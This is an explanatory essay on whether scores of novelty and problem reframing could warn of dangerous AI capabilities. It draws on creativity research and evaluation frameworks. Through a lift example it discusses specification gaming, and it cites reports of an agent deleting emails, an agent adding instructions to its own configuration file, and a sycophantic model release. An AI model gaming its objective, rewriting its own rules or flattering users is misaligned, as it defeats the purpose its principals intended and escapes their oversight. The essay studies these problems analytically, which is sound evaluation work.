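# Measuring Open-Ended Novelty in AI Systems as a Dangerous-Capability Signal

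## Why novelty might warn of danger

Open-ended novelty is a system's capacity to keep producing things that differ from what came before. Researchers have tried to measure it, mostly for scientific or artistic reasons, in computational creativity (programs that compose music or invent jokes), artificial life (evolution run inside computers) and, more recently, machine learning. It also matters to people who test AI systems for safety, because a system that can change how a problem is posed, as well as search for answers to it, may be a better researcher and may also be better at following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. A score that rose with this ability could serve as an early warning. Whether any existing score does so is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how novelty is defined.

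### Novelty, value and surprise

Novelty is how far an output differs from a stated body of earlier outputs, called the reference set. The term has no meaning until someone names the reference set, because a tune can be new to the child who hums it but old to everyone else. Novelty is separate from value, which is how well an output serves a purpose or meets a standard. For example, a page of random letters is almost certainly both new and worthless.

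Much of the vocabulary for discussing novelty comes from Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she defined creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable, and gave "novel" two meanings. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. It is H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before.

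In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), a National Humanities Center essay for general readers, Boden added surprise to the definition and matched three kinds of surprise to three ways of having an idea.

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The surprise is that of an unlikely event, like an outsider winning the Derby.
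- Exploratory creativity finds new and valuable ideas inside a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a given set of rules and assumptions allows. Noughts and crosses is a space so small that players have long since made every possible move. Chess is not. A good new idea in chess surprises people because it was available all along.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that ideas it excluded become available. The surprise is at something that had seemed impossible.

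Boden's example of transformation is benzene. If every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé allowed the string to close into a ring, and that one change led to aromatic chemistry, which other chemists spent many years exploring.

Two of Boden's qualifications matter for detecting transformation by measurement. First, exploration and transformation have no sharp boundary. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something the old rules forbade, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Second, transformation is rare. Boden says the vast majority of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring spaces that his few moments of transformation had opened.

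The value of a new idea is also hard to judge, because judges who share the old assumptions may give their lowest marks to the ideas that change the most. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries, for example, reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands.

### The slow lift

Changing the rules can be more modest than Kekulé's ring. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a building whose employees complain that the lifts are too slow. Running the lifts faster would be unsafe, but a designer who takes the problem to be the frustration of waiting, rather than speed, can improve the waiting area. This is reframing, which means replacing the assumptions, representation or goal under which one is working on a problem. Shin and colleagues distinguish it from rewording the problem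 statement, which doesn't change what the problem is about.

If the lift were instead in a block of flats, where a faster motor would be safe, the landlord might judge the building manager by the number of complaints from tenants. The manager could reduce complaints by speeding up the lift or making the wait pleasant. The manager could also close the complaints desk, and the count would fall to zero by the end of the day. Shin and colleagues do not consider this last option.

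Someone who speeds up the lift accepts the problem as posed. Making the lobby pleasant and closing the complaints desk both drop the assumption that the lift must change, but only the pleasant lobby helps the tenants. Closing the desk just reduces the number of recorded complaints. This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose.

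A novelty measure that used ordinary lift repairs as its reference set might give the lobby and the closed desk similar scores, since both are very different from a new motor. Telling them apart requires a judgement of value, which has to start from what the landlord really wanted. Closing the desk is also an old trick, and a model that had read about it could copy it without reframing anything, so gaming alone does not prove that a system can reframe.

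Shin and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o, a leading public model in August 2024, helped 280 people with design experience find better frames, and found no significant gain in novelty or usefulness. Because they tested how much an older model helped designers, their result doesn't show how well a current system reframes problems by itself.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues for such tests and pairs them with tests of propensity, which is how often a model does something when free to choose. A model's skill at deception, for example, need not match how often it tries to deceive. Google DeepMind titled its plain-language summary of the work *An early warning system for novel AI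 risks*.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference between capabilities and propensities mathematically. A standard model from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how steeply the probability rises, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. In this model, more ability always raises the probability of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

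They give the example of a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second offer is best, but an over-cautious player takes the first and a reckless player takes the last. In trials on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

Reframing depends on both ability and tendency. A manager needs the ability to see that the waiting area matters, and the tendency to look for such things. That tendency plausibly has its own useful range, since a manager who never reframes will consider only the motor, while one who reframes every request will never get a lift repaired. A novelty score taken from a model's unprompted answers reflects both ability and tendency, so a low score could mean that the model cannot reframe or that it usually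 doesn't.

A model's general skill also does not reveal how it will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures models' propensity, or tendency, to act unsafely in agent tasks. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety, which means that quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in safety. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI requires providers to examine propensities as well as capabilities.

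### The case for a novelty signal

Evaluators work from lists, such as the nine dangerous capabilities named by Shevlane and colleagues, which include cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. Invention is part of some of these capabilities, as in discoveries that unlock new weapons, but it is not listed separately. The European code specifies four risks that providers must always assess and calls on them to look for others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits close tracking to capabilities for which the company can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and can construct or adopt tests. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it excludes any capability whose pathway to harm nobody has thought of.

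An evaluators' list of behaviours contains only those they foresaw, so it doesn't cover what a system does when it reframes its task. In the same way, the landlord's inspector who checks only the motor, cables and doors will miss that the desk downstairs is shut. To warn of danger, novelty should therefore be measured against what the evaluators anticipated, rather than against the system's own past or the whole of history. They may not have anticipated a trick that is decades old in another field.

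Shevlane and colleagues concede that evaluators will struggle to anticipate every route to extreme harm, especially with highly capable models, which "could find creative strategies for achieving their goals". Three years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors, states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that developers often discover unexpected ones only after deployment.

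An early worry about creativity itself came from artificial life research. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) considered search algorithms that keep innovating, as biological evolution does, instead of converging on a target. They distinguished three things that can differ: the ideal objective, which is what the designer wants; the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm rewards; and the agent incentives, which are what the resulting creatures or programs end up pursuing.

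In ordinary machine learning, designers can reward almost exactly what they want. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, designers choose incentives by guessing which conditions will produce something good, so they control the result less directly. Evolution, for instance, selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced humans, who have desires of their own and invented birth control to avoid reproducing.

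Ecoffet and colleagues argued that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from people escaping the incentives that made them. A designer who prevents every such divergence may therefore lose what the search was meant to find. They called this a tension between creativity and control, and said they had few confident recommendations for resolving it. One experiment they proposed is to run an open-ended search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and see how far the copies drift apart. Their evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did severe ecological damage without solving the original problem.

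In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) updated the argument for agents built on language models. They first circulated the paper in 2025 and revised it for a 2026 machine-learning conference. A system is open-ended in this sense if it keeps producing outputs that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Safety engineers usually list the ways a product can fail and check each one. Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can write this list in advance if the outputs keep getting harder to predict.

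They add that a safety certificate can go out of date. Suppose an evaluator uses current knowledge to estimate the expected harm of a system's outputs, and approves those below some threshold. That approval does not cover a later, stranger output whose estimated harm is above the threshold.

The argument is sound but limited, because novelty by itself makes later outputs less predictable without making them more harmful. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they say that alignment failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. They likewise rely on argument and illustration for their claim that speed, novelty and safety form a triangle, in which gains in two must reduce the third. No experiment in the paper varies one of the three and measures the others.

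The incidents they cite are also mixed. In one, an agent running on the OpenClaw software deleted a user's emails after the program that condenses its memory had dropped an instruction to ask first. This was a memory failure and required no creativity. In another, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the drift in its behaviour for two weeks. This is closer to the worry, since the agent was changing its own rules.

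Both papers are about processes that keep running and changing, whereas an evaluator often has a fixed model and a few weeks. Neither proposes treating a high novelty score as a warning. Sheth and colleagues come closest when they suggest novelty budgets, which limit how much successive outputs may change. An overseer would need a working measure of novelty to enforce such a budget.

### The case against

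Most novelty is harmless. A language model asked for a sonnet will usually write a new one, and a warning system that flagged every new sonnet would soon be switched off. Sheth and colleagues say their central concern is unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe, not creativity itself. They accept freer exploration in art and games, and note that open-ended methods can help testers find weaknesses in other models.

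Ordinary skill accounts for most of the danger on record. The recent harms that Casper and colleagues describe include cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, and chatbots that supported vulnerable users in harmful beliefs. They say existing methods could have prevented many of these incidents. They also cite a case from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to identify excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. Better tests for sycophancy might have caught the problem, but a novelty score would probably not have flagged it, because telling people what they want to hear is not new behaviour.

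OpenAI's framework makes novelty a mark of its top risk level, at least on paper. A model reaches the lower "High" level when it significantly increases existing risks, for instance by helping a novice to create a known biological threat, so competence is enough. The "Critical" level means a qualitatively new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The framework describes novel cyber operations as generally the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

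A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies from a high-level goal, or by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. It cited advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity but did not say which of the two conditions Astra might meet.

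Each previously unknown software flaw that a model finds is new, but a model might find thousands by applying familiar methods faster and more persistently than people do, which Boden would call exploration. A novelty score that rose with that kind of skill would add little to what evaluators already learn from hacking tests. To be useful, the score would have to identify a model that changes its approach, for example by looking for someone who already has access to a system instead of searching for flaws in its security.

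## Stating what counts as reframing

An evaluator has to describe a model's approach before they can detect that the model has changed it. This takes some care because people rarely write down the assumptions behind their work.

In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), Geraint Wiggins tried to make Boden's account of creativity precise enough to compare creative systems. He thought Boden had not clearly separated the rules that define a conceptual space from the rules someone follows to find things in it. Most later attempts to formalise Boden's ideas start from Wiggins's distinction.

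### Four things to write down

The framework has four main parts.

- The universe, U, contains every possible concept, finished or half-formed. It includes an empty concept, ⊤, a blank from which a search can start.
- The admissibility rules, R, pick out the members of U that count as the right sort of thing. The concepts that satisfy R make up the conceptual space, C.
- The traversal rules, T, describe how a particular creator gets from the concepts already in hand to new ones.
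- The value rules, E, pick out the concepts worth having.

A score between 0 and 1 measures how well a concept satisfies R or E, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as satisfying it. One step of search turns an ordered list of concepts into another list: c_out = ⟨⟨R, T, E⟩⟩(c_in). The double brackets stand for whatever mechanism applies the rules. R and E appear beside T because a creator may judge what is proper or good when deciding where to look next. Starting from ⊤ and repeating the step without limit gives every concept the creator could reach.

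The reachable concepts may not match the conceptual space. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a hymn tune at sight in the style of Bach, with a student struggling to do it for the first time. Both accept the same rules about what a Bach chorale is, so they share R, but they differ in T, and the student will miss many good harmonies that R permits.

This scheme allows two kinds of transformation. Changing R alters what counts as admissible, as when Kekulé let carbon chains close into rings. Changing T leaves the space the same but lets one creator get to parts of it that were out of reach. Wiggins treats both as searches. Rules are expressions in some language, so the possible rule sets form their own universe, which a creator can search using a second layer of admissibility, traversal and value rules. Transformation is therefore exploration at the level of rules. At a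 minimum, a new rule set is worth having if it brings in a new concept that scores well under the original E. Kekulé's rings met this condition because chemists still judged any proposed structure by whether it explained the data.

Wiggins adds that a true transformer must in some sense be aware of its own rules, and he treats happy accidents as a separate category. An evaluator who sees only outputs cannot check for this awareness. Wiggins concedes that a lucky find in a familiar space, a change of R, and a change of T would probably often look the same from the outside.

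### Aberration

One kind of event is easier to see. Sometimes a creator's search runs outside the conceptual space and reaches concepts that R excludes. Wiggins calls this aberration, and chose the unflattering word because audiences often greet changes to an accepted style with hostility. If B is the set of reachable concepts outside C, and V is the part of B that satisfies E, there are three cases:

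- perfect aberration, where V = B and everything out of bounds turns out to be valuable;
- productive aberration, where only some of it is;
- pointless aberration, where V is empty.

After perfect aberration, the creator should revise R to admit the new concepts. After productive aberration, the creator should widen R just enough to admit the valuable concepts and adjust T to avoid the rest. After pointless aberration, the creator should correct only T.

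Aberration occurs while the old rules are still in place, so it is a reason to change them but not yet a transformation. An observer can detect it from the outputs, a written R and a written E, without access to the creator's mind.

### The lift, step by step

In the previous section's example, a landlord judges the manager of a block of flats by the number of complaints. The framework applies to this example as follows.

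1. U contains everything the manager could conceivably do.
2. R is the assumption that the remedy must change the lift. C therefore holds new motors, quicker doors and better control software.
3. T is the manager's habit of going through the machine part by part. From ⊤, which here means "do something", the search moves to "do something to the motor" and then to "fit a faster motor".
4. E needs two versions. One favours whatever lowers the number of recorded complaints, which is what the landlord counts. The other favours whatever makes the wait less annoying, which is what the landlord wants.

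Fitting the faster motor is exploration. Suppose the manager instead stops thinking about parts and considers how people use the lift over the day, and so has the empty car return to the ground floor before the morning rush. This remedy was already in C, so R has not changed, but the old way of searching would never have found it, so T has.

Next the manager thinks about the people who complain, and this leads to the lobby and the complaints desk, which are both outside C.

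| Remedy | Changes the lift | Fewer recorded complaints | Less annoying wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster motor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty car returns to the ground floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasanter lobby | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closed complaints desk | No | Yes | No |

If E is the landlord's count, the last two remedies are both valuable and the aberration is perfect. Following the prescribed response would add both to R and teach the manager that closing the desk is a normal way to fix a lift. If E is the tenants' comfort, only the lobby remedy is valuable, so the aberration is productive rather than perfect. The response would then add the lobby remedy to R and teach the manager to avoid closing the desk.

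So aberration could be used to flag when a system finds something valuable outside the rules. Like a novelty score, it still depends on a judgement of value, and Wiggins deferred the question of how to make that judgement.

A follow-up would help show whether the rules had changed. A manager who buys one bench for the lobby and then goes back to motors has had an isolated idea, but one who goes on to try mirrors, better lighting and a screen showing the lift's position has probably dropped the old R.

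### Exploring a larger space

The terms "conceptual space" and "transformation" are so vague that it is hard to say what evidence would refute a claim about them. In *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012), Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, tidied the framework and identified part of the problem. The upper level sorts rule sets into acceptable, valuable and reachable ones but does not define when one system is a transformation of another. Under Ritchie's definition, a new system is a revision of the old one if the upper-level search can reach it from there, and a revision is a transformation if it also changes which concepts are admissible, or how admissible they are.

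This criterion is precise but very easy to meet. Ritchie points out that changing a single concept is enough, so a manager who accepts one lobby bench as part of lift maintenance would count as having transformed it. He leaves any stricter requirement to those who think transformation means radical change.

An evaluator can also make any transformation count as exploration by writing R broadly enough. If R had been "the remedy must change something in the building", the lobby would have been inside C from the start, and the manager who thought of it would have been exploring. In the extreme case, C is as large as U and exploration can reach everything. Wiggins saw this and called the boundary between exploration and transformation "ill-defined". He kept the distinction because he understands R as an agreement among the people who work in a field, so changing it affects all of them. Thornton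 (2007), in *How thinking inside the box can become thinking outside the box*, gave up the sharp boundary and treated the two as ends of a continuum.

Agreement is a reasonable basis for R in organic chemistry, but it helps less when someone gives a language model a one-off problem, because no community has settled what a proper answer looks like. Grace and Maher's *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (2015) argued that each member of a field has to learn the field's rules from examples anyway. It gave every system its own R, replaced the yes-or-no boundary with the likelihood of meeting a given concept, and added a measure of the system's confidence in that estimate. Without the confidence measure, an unexpected concept would look the same as one the system knew nothing about.

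Ritchie draws a related distinction between assessing a system by its own norms and values and assessing it by independent ones, such as the opinions of human judges. The evaluator of a language model usually has only the independent kind, and the two may disagree. The lobby may be an ordinary suggestion by the standards of a model trained on hundreds of design textbooks.

That would be a serious flaw in a study of the model's psychology. It matters less for a warning, because an R in the evaluators' own words records what they anticipated, provided they write it before they see the answers.

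### From forbidden ideas to unlikely ones

Computational creativity researchers have rarely studied transformational creativity. In *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026), Luke and Cronin reviewed 755 papers from the field's main conference between 2010 and 2025. The word "transformational" appeared in 79 of them, and only 37, about 5%, discussed transformational creativity more than in passing. The share in recent years was half that in the early years. Luke and Cronin think this neglect is a mistake, because exploratory creativity is mostly search and optimisation, which engineers already understand well.

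They also propose to do without R. They think Kekulé was unlikely to see a ring-shaped benzene molecule because it was too unusual, not because it was invalid to him. So they replace the boundary with a probability, P(r | L), where r is an idea and L is the log of ideas the creator has produced or knows about. Each way of thinking about a problem makes some ideas likely and others very unlikely. Transformation means moving to a different way of thinking, under which formerly remote ideas come easily. A creator does this when stuck, and judges each way of thinking by the value and novelty of the ideas it has led to so far.

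Transformation in this sense is an everyday event. Luke and Cronin give the example of a golf coach who tells a beginner to hold the club as if it were a bird.

Probability suits language models because an evaluator can estimate it by giving a model the lift problem a thousand times and counting the answers that mention the lobby. If 2 answers mentioned it at the start of a long working session and 400 did at the end, something during the session would have made the model more likely to produce that idea. The evaluator could conclude this without deciding whether the rules had ever excluded the lobby.

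Many uninteresting changes also shift probabilities, such as adding a hint to the prompt or increasing the randomness with which the model picks its words. Luke and Cronin set no threshold for how large a shift must be to count, so the old argument about trivial transformations returns in a new form.

In *Overcoming Algorithmic Bias as a Measure of Computational Creativity* (2024), Demke and Ventura suggested a way to rule out luck. They call a search strategy inspired if it can reach a highly valued concept in the time available. A system is biased if it rates its best uninspired strategy above its best inspired one by more than some margin β. To overcome the bias, it must later reverse that ranking by the same margin, and the strategy it then chooses must find something valuable. A system that finds the answer by luck and still prefers its old strategy does not pass. The test is good in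 theory, but the tester must know how the system ranks its own strategies.

Luke and Cronin distinguish changes in value from reframing. If the manager stops caring about tenants and starts caring about the count, closing the desk becomes attractive. But the manager may have considered closing it long before and rejected the idea, in which case no new way of thinking was necessary.

### A changed hypothesis

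*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) bases the definition on the mind that encounters an idea rather than on the idea itself. It draws on formal learning theory, which studies what an idealised learner can work out from an endless series of examples. In the paper's illustration, a customer in a record shop names one song after another from a genre she calls grey music, and the shop assistant keeps revising his idea of what grey music is.

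Let σ be the sequence of examples so far, and M(σ) the rule that the learner M holds after seeing σ. An example a is novel if it does not occur in σ. It is transformative if it makes the learner change its rule, that is, if M(σ) ≠ M(σ ⋄ a), where σ ⋄ a is σ with a added at the end.

Three results follow, and the proofs are short.

- Novelty is not sufficient for transformation. A stubborn learner that gives the same rule whatever it hears will meet endless new songs and never change.
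- Novelty is not necessary either. A fickle learner whose rule depends only on how many songs it has heard will change even when the customer repeats herself.
- For a learner that ignores order and repetition, novelty is necessary. A repeated song leaves the set of known songs as it was, so the rule stays the same too.

The third result doesn't cover language models, because their answers can change with the order of the material in the prompt. For language models, no general law links novelty to a change of rules in either direction. This finding is limited because the proofs use deliberately contrived learners and apply "novel" to a learner's input, whereas a novelty score usually describes a system's output. A strong correlation between the two in real systems would be compatible with all three results.

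The record shop also illustrates a problem that Espírito Santo and colleagues call the evaluator conundrum. The customer cannot see the assistant's rule, only hear the songs he suggests, and no finite number of correct suggestions proves that he has the genre exactly right. Someone who tries to infer a language model's assumptions from its answers faces the same problem.

They also point out that a creator who learns something and then explores looks much like one who changes the rules while exploring, so an observer has to fix a starting point to tell the two apart. For a language model, the starting point might be the moment it receives the task. A lobby idea that it picked up in training would then count as preparation.

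### How much a change disturbs

None of these definitions distinguishes large changes from small ones. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) offers a way to do this by counting dependencies. It represents a field as a network of constraints, with an arrow from each constraint to any broader one it depends on. Constraints that depend on nothing else are axioms. A constraint's transformative potential is the number of others that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

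In the lift example, "the motor must fit the existing shaft" depends on "the remedy is a stronger motor", which depends on "the remedy makes the lift faster", which depends on "the remedy changes the lift". Their potentials, in that order, are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Questioning whether the motor must fit the shaft leaves the other statements intact, while questioning whether the remedy must change the lift disturbs the whole chain.

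Schapiro and colleagues prove that, in any network with at least one dependent rule, the constraint with the greatest potential is an axiom. If a rule depends on another constraint u, then the rule and everything that depends on it also depend on u, so u has at least one more dependent than the rule. If u also depends on something, the same reasoning applies to u, and so on until the chain ends at an axiom.

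Their historical examples are larger. When Einstein replaced absolute space and time, the formula for momentum had to change from p = mv to p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²), which gives nearly the same answer at low speeds. Changing Euclid's parallel postulate meant the angles of a triangle no longer had to add up to 180 degrees.

The theorem is correct but limited. It does not show that every axiom outranks every rule, since an axiom with no dependents scores zero. The count also depends on who draws the network, because splitting one rule into five raises the potential of everything beneath it. Schapiro and colleagues say that the theory may suit formal subjects such as mathematics best, and that it explains why past discoveries were so transformative but does not reconstruct how anyone made them. Potential also measures only the size of the disturbance, so abandoning "the manager works for the tenants"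 would score high because it would disturb many other rules.

### Fixed requirements and loose assumptions

An evaluator therefore needs to know which constraints a solver may change. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) presents a prompting method that takes a language model through Boden's three kinds of creativity. The method divides a problem's constraints into H, the fixed requirements of the task, and R, the rules or assumptions that the solver may alter. A solution has to address the problem while satisfying both sets.

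In the transformational version, the model lists the assumptions in R and proposes changes to them, such as removing, relaxing or inverting one. Each proposal must then pass three yes-or-no checks:

- Does it preserve the goal?
- Does it preserve the core difficulty of the problem?
- Does it open up a meaningfully different set of solutions?

Only proposals that pass all three go forward, and the model then looks for solutions under the new assumptions.

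In the lift example, H would include making the wait less of a nuisance for residents. "The remedy need not change the lift" passes all three checks. Closing the desk fails the first check, and "Suppose nobody lives above the ground floor" fails the second because it makes the problem disappear.

The results were mixed. In one task GPT-4o had to cut delays at a single-lane bridge without building anything, and in another it had to reduce peak electricity demand without ever cutting off medical equipment. Human judges gave the transformational method the highest creativity scores on both. Averaged over ten answers, it scored 0.68 on the bridge task, against 0.65 for the best rival method, and 0.62 against 0.56 on the electricity task. On 100 tasks that asked a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, for scientific hypotheses, the same method came sixth out of seven. When Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani removed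 only the rule-changing step, a model judge preferred the full version in just 54.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

Their analysis of the failures is more useful for measurement. The model sometimes found a promising change of assumption but failed to carry its consequences into the final answer. When the researchers made it spell out a consequence first, its average rank on a set of failed cases rose from seventh to between second and third. A test that scores only final answers could therefore miss reframing that happened earlier in the process.

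The three checks are the clearest statement so far of what an evaluator should ask, but in this method the same model proposes the changes and decides whether they preserve the goal. Someone testing for specification gaming would want a separate judge to make that decision.

### A working scale

Put together, these definitions suggest a scale with four steps, ordered by what the solver changes.

| Step | What changes | In the block of flats | Does the task survive? |
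|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Only the description | "The lift is slow" becomes "journeys take too long" | Yes |
| Representation | How the solver pictures the problem | The lift becomes a queue of people instead of a machine | Yes |
| Assumed constraint | A rule that the solver took for granted | The remedy need not involve the lift | Yes, if the rule was not a requirement |
| Goal | What counts as success | A low count replaces contented tenants | No, unless the person who set the task agrees |

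A change in how a problem is written can prompt reframing, but it does not count as reframing. Demke and Ventura describe an experiment with a classic puzzle in which people must fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution is to use the box as a shelf. Underlining the names of the objects in the instructions doubled the number of people who solved it. An evaluator should therefore look at what the solver does after restating a problem, and give no credit for the restatement itself.

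A change of representation mostly affects T. Demke and Ventura illustrate it with a puzzle in which 8809 = 6, 7856 = 3 and 3315 = 0, and the solver must find the value of 6666. Arithmetic doesn't solve it. The solver has to see the digits as shapes and count the holes, two in an 8 and one in each 0, 4, 6 or 9, so the answer is 4. The new representation leaves the goal and the permitted answers the same.

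Dropping an assumed constraint changes R, and the evaluator needs the list of fixed requirements to check that the constraint was only assumed. In the bridge problem, proposing a second bridge would reduce delays, but the instructions ruled out building, so this answer serves the same goal by changing the task.

Replacing the goal changes E. A manager can also question the goal by telling the landlord that the count is a poor measure and suggesting a survey of tenants. This leaves the decision to the landlord, who is entitled to make it, while quietly closing the desk does not.

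The closed desk is the hardest case to classify. The landlord's written instruction mentions only the number of complaints, so by that standard closing the desk looks like dropping an assumption and belongs in the same category as the lobby case. But it replaces the goal the landlord had in mind. Evaluators who score answers against the written objective alone will put specification gaming one step too low, in the same row as the most useful kind of reframing.

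The steps don't measure difficulty or ingenuity. Wiggins argued that a hard-won discovery inside an existing space can matter more than many transformations. An answer's place on the scale also doesn't depend on whether the model copied it. The scale works only if evaluators decide in advance which constraints are requirements, because after reading a clever answer they can easily persuade themselves that the rule it broke was never important.

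## Scoring outputs against what already exists

With a written list of assumptions, a person can classify a few dozen answers by hand. A model under test may produce thousands, so evaluators need a program to score them. To build one, they have to choose a reference set, a way of representing each output, a distance between representations, and a check on value. *A Brief Review of Approaches to Design Novelty Assessment* (Brown, 2021) questions whether design researchers know how to make these choices well. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) reports many proposals in that field, no consensus, and open questions about the reliability and validity of many of the methods.

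Three answers to the slow-lift problem provide a simple test for any score. Installing mirrors in the lobby is a helpful reframing, closing the complaints desk is specification gaming, and a string of random words is noise. A good score for reframing would rank the mirrors above both a faster motor and the random words, and would distinguish the mirrors from closing the desk.

### The reference set

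A reference set has a date and a source, which might be one designer, a company, an industry or the whole world. Brown points out that the Sydney Opera House counted as new when it opened, but the same design would not today. Brown also recommends comparing things of the same type, because a car differs greatly from a milk jug without being an original car.

Researchers have compared language models' outputs with the training corpus, other models' answers, human writing and the text of the prompt. Whether an output counts as new can depend on which of these they use. For example, installing mirrors is an old remedy for complaints about slow lifts, so the suggestion is unlikely to be new relative to a large training corpus, but it is new relative to a prompt that mentions only the lift.

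The evaluators' own list of expected answers is the reference set best suited to a warning, but it is short. Almost everything falls outside it, including nonsense, so evaluators have to rely more on the check on value.

### Representation and distance

The simplest representation is a list of attributes with numerical values. One method that Brown reviews, from Maher and Fisher, uses the ordinary straight-line distance between a new design x and an earlier design d:

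dist(x, d) = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − dᵢ)²)

The novelty of x is its distance to the nearest earlier design. Maher and Fisher suggest comparing that distance with the average nearest-neighbour distance in the set, since a gap that is large among near-identical designs may be ordinary among varied ones.

Another approach, from Shah and colleagues, scores the novelty of a feature as (T − C)/T, where T is the number of ideas that people produced for some function and C is the number that share the feature. If 50 people each suggest one remedy for the lift and 3 of the remedies change the lobby, a lobby remedy scores 47/50, or 0.94. If only one person suggests closing the desk, that scores 0.98. Brown remarks that this seems to measure the capabilities of the participants, because any outsider looks original when compared with an unimaginative group.

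Both methods depend on which attributes someone chose to record. Suppose an evaluator describes each remedy by its effect on motor power, door speed and the number of cars. Mirrors change none of these, so their distance from doing nothing is zero. Both methods assume that future designs will fit the representation already in use, which Grace and Maher call the "expectation of continuity", but reframing often breaks that assumption.

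A representation with several levels can do better. Chakrabarti and Khadilkar described designs by need, task, structure, working principle, technology and implementation, and gave more weight to differences in the levels listed first. A faster motor changes the implementation, while mirrors change the task from moving people to occupying them. But closing the desk replaces the tenants' need with the landlord's figures, which is a change at the first level, so it would probably get the highest score. Brown adds that the weights are guesses, and that descriptions of finished designs rarely record the levels.

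Researchers who work with text usually use a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The distance between two embeddings a and b is normally 1 − cos(a, b), where cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between them. Embeddings remove the need to choose attributes by hand, but they make it hard to say which differences the distance reflects.

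### Ritchie's ratios

Distance does not separate good ideas from bad ones. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) sets out criteria that take value into account as well. Each output x is rated from 0 to 1 on typicality, typ(x), which is how well it represents the kind of thing the program is meant to produce, and on value, val(x), which is how good it is. The criteria also use an inspiring set, I, which contains the examples that guided the program's construction.

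If R is the set of outputs, each of Ritchie's 18 criteria asks whether an average or a ratio exceeds some threshold. Two of the ratios are especially relevant to novelty:

- the share of outputs that are new, 1 − |R ∩ I| / |R|;
- the share of the new outputs that are both untypical and valuable.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the lift problem. Judges rate each answer's typicality by comparing it with ordinary lift maintenance, and its value by the tenants' comfort. An answer is untypical if it scores 0.4 or less for typicality, and valuable if it scores 0.6 or more for value.

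| Answer | Typicality | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Faster motor | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Quicker doors | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Empty car returns to the ground floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second lift shaft | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mirrors in the lobby | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Seats in the lobby | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Screen showing the lift's position | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Closed complaints desk | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Motor painted blue | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

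Suppose the inspiring set is a lift manual that lists only the faster motor and the quicker doors. Eight of the ten answers are new, so the first ratio is 0.8. Three of those eight (the mirrors, the seats and the screen) are untypical and valuable, so the second ratio is 3/8, or 0.375. If the threshold for the second ratio is 0.3, the model passes.

Adding a design textbook that mentions mirrors, seats and screens lowers the first ratio to 0.5. None of the five remaining answers is both untypical and valuable, so the second ratio is 0 and the model fails, although its answers and their ratings have not changed.

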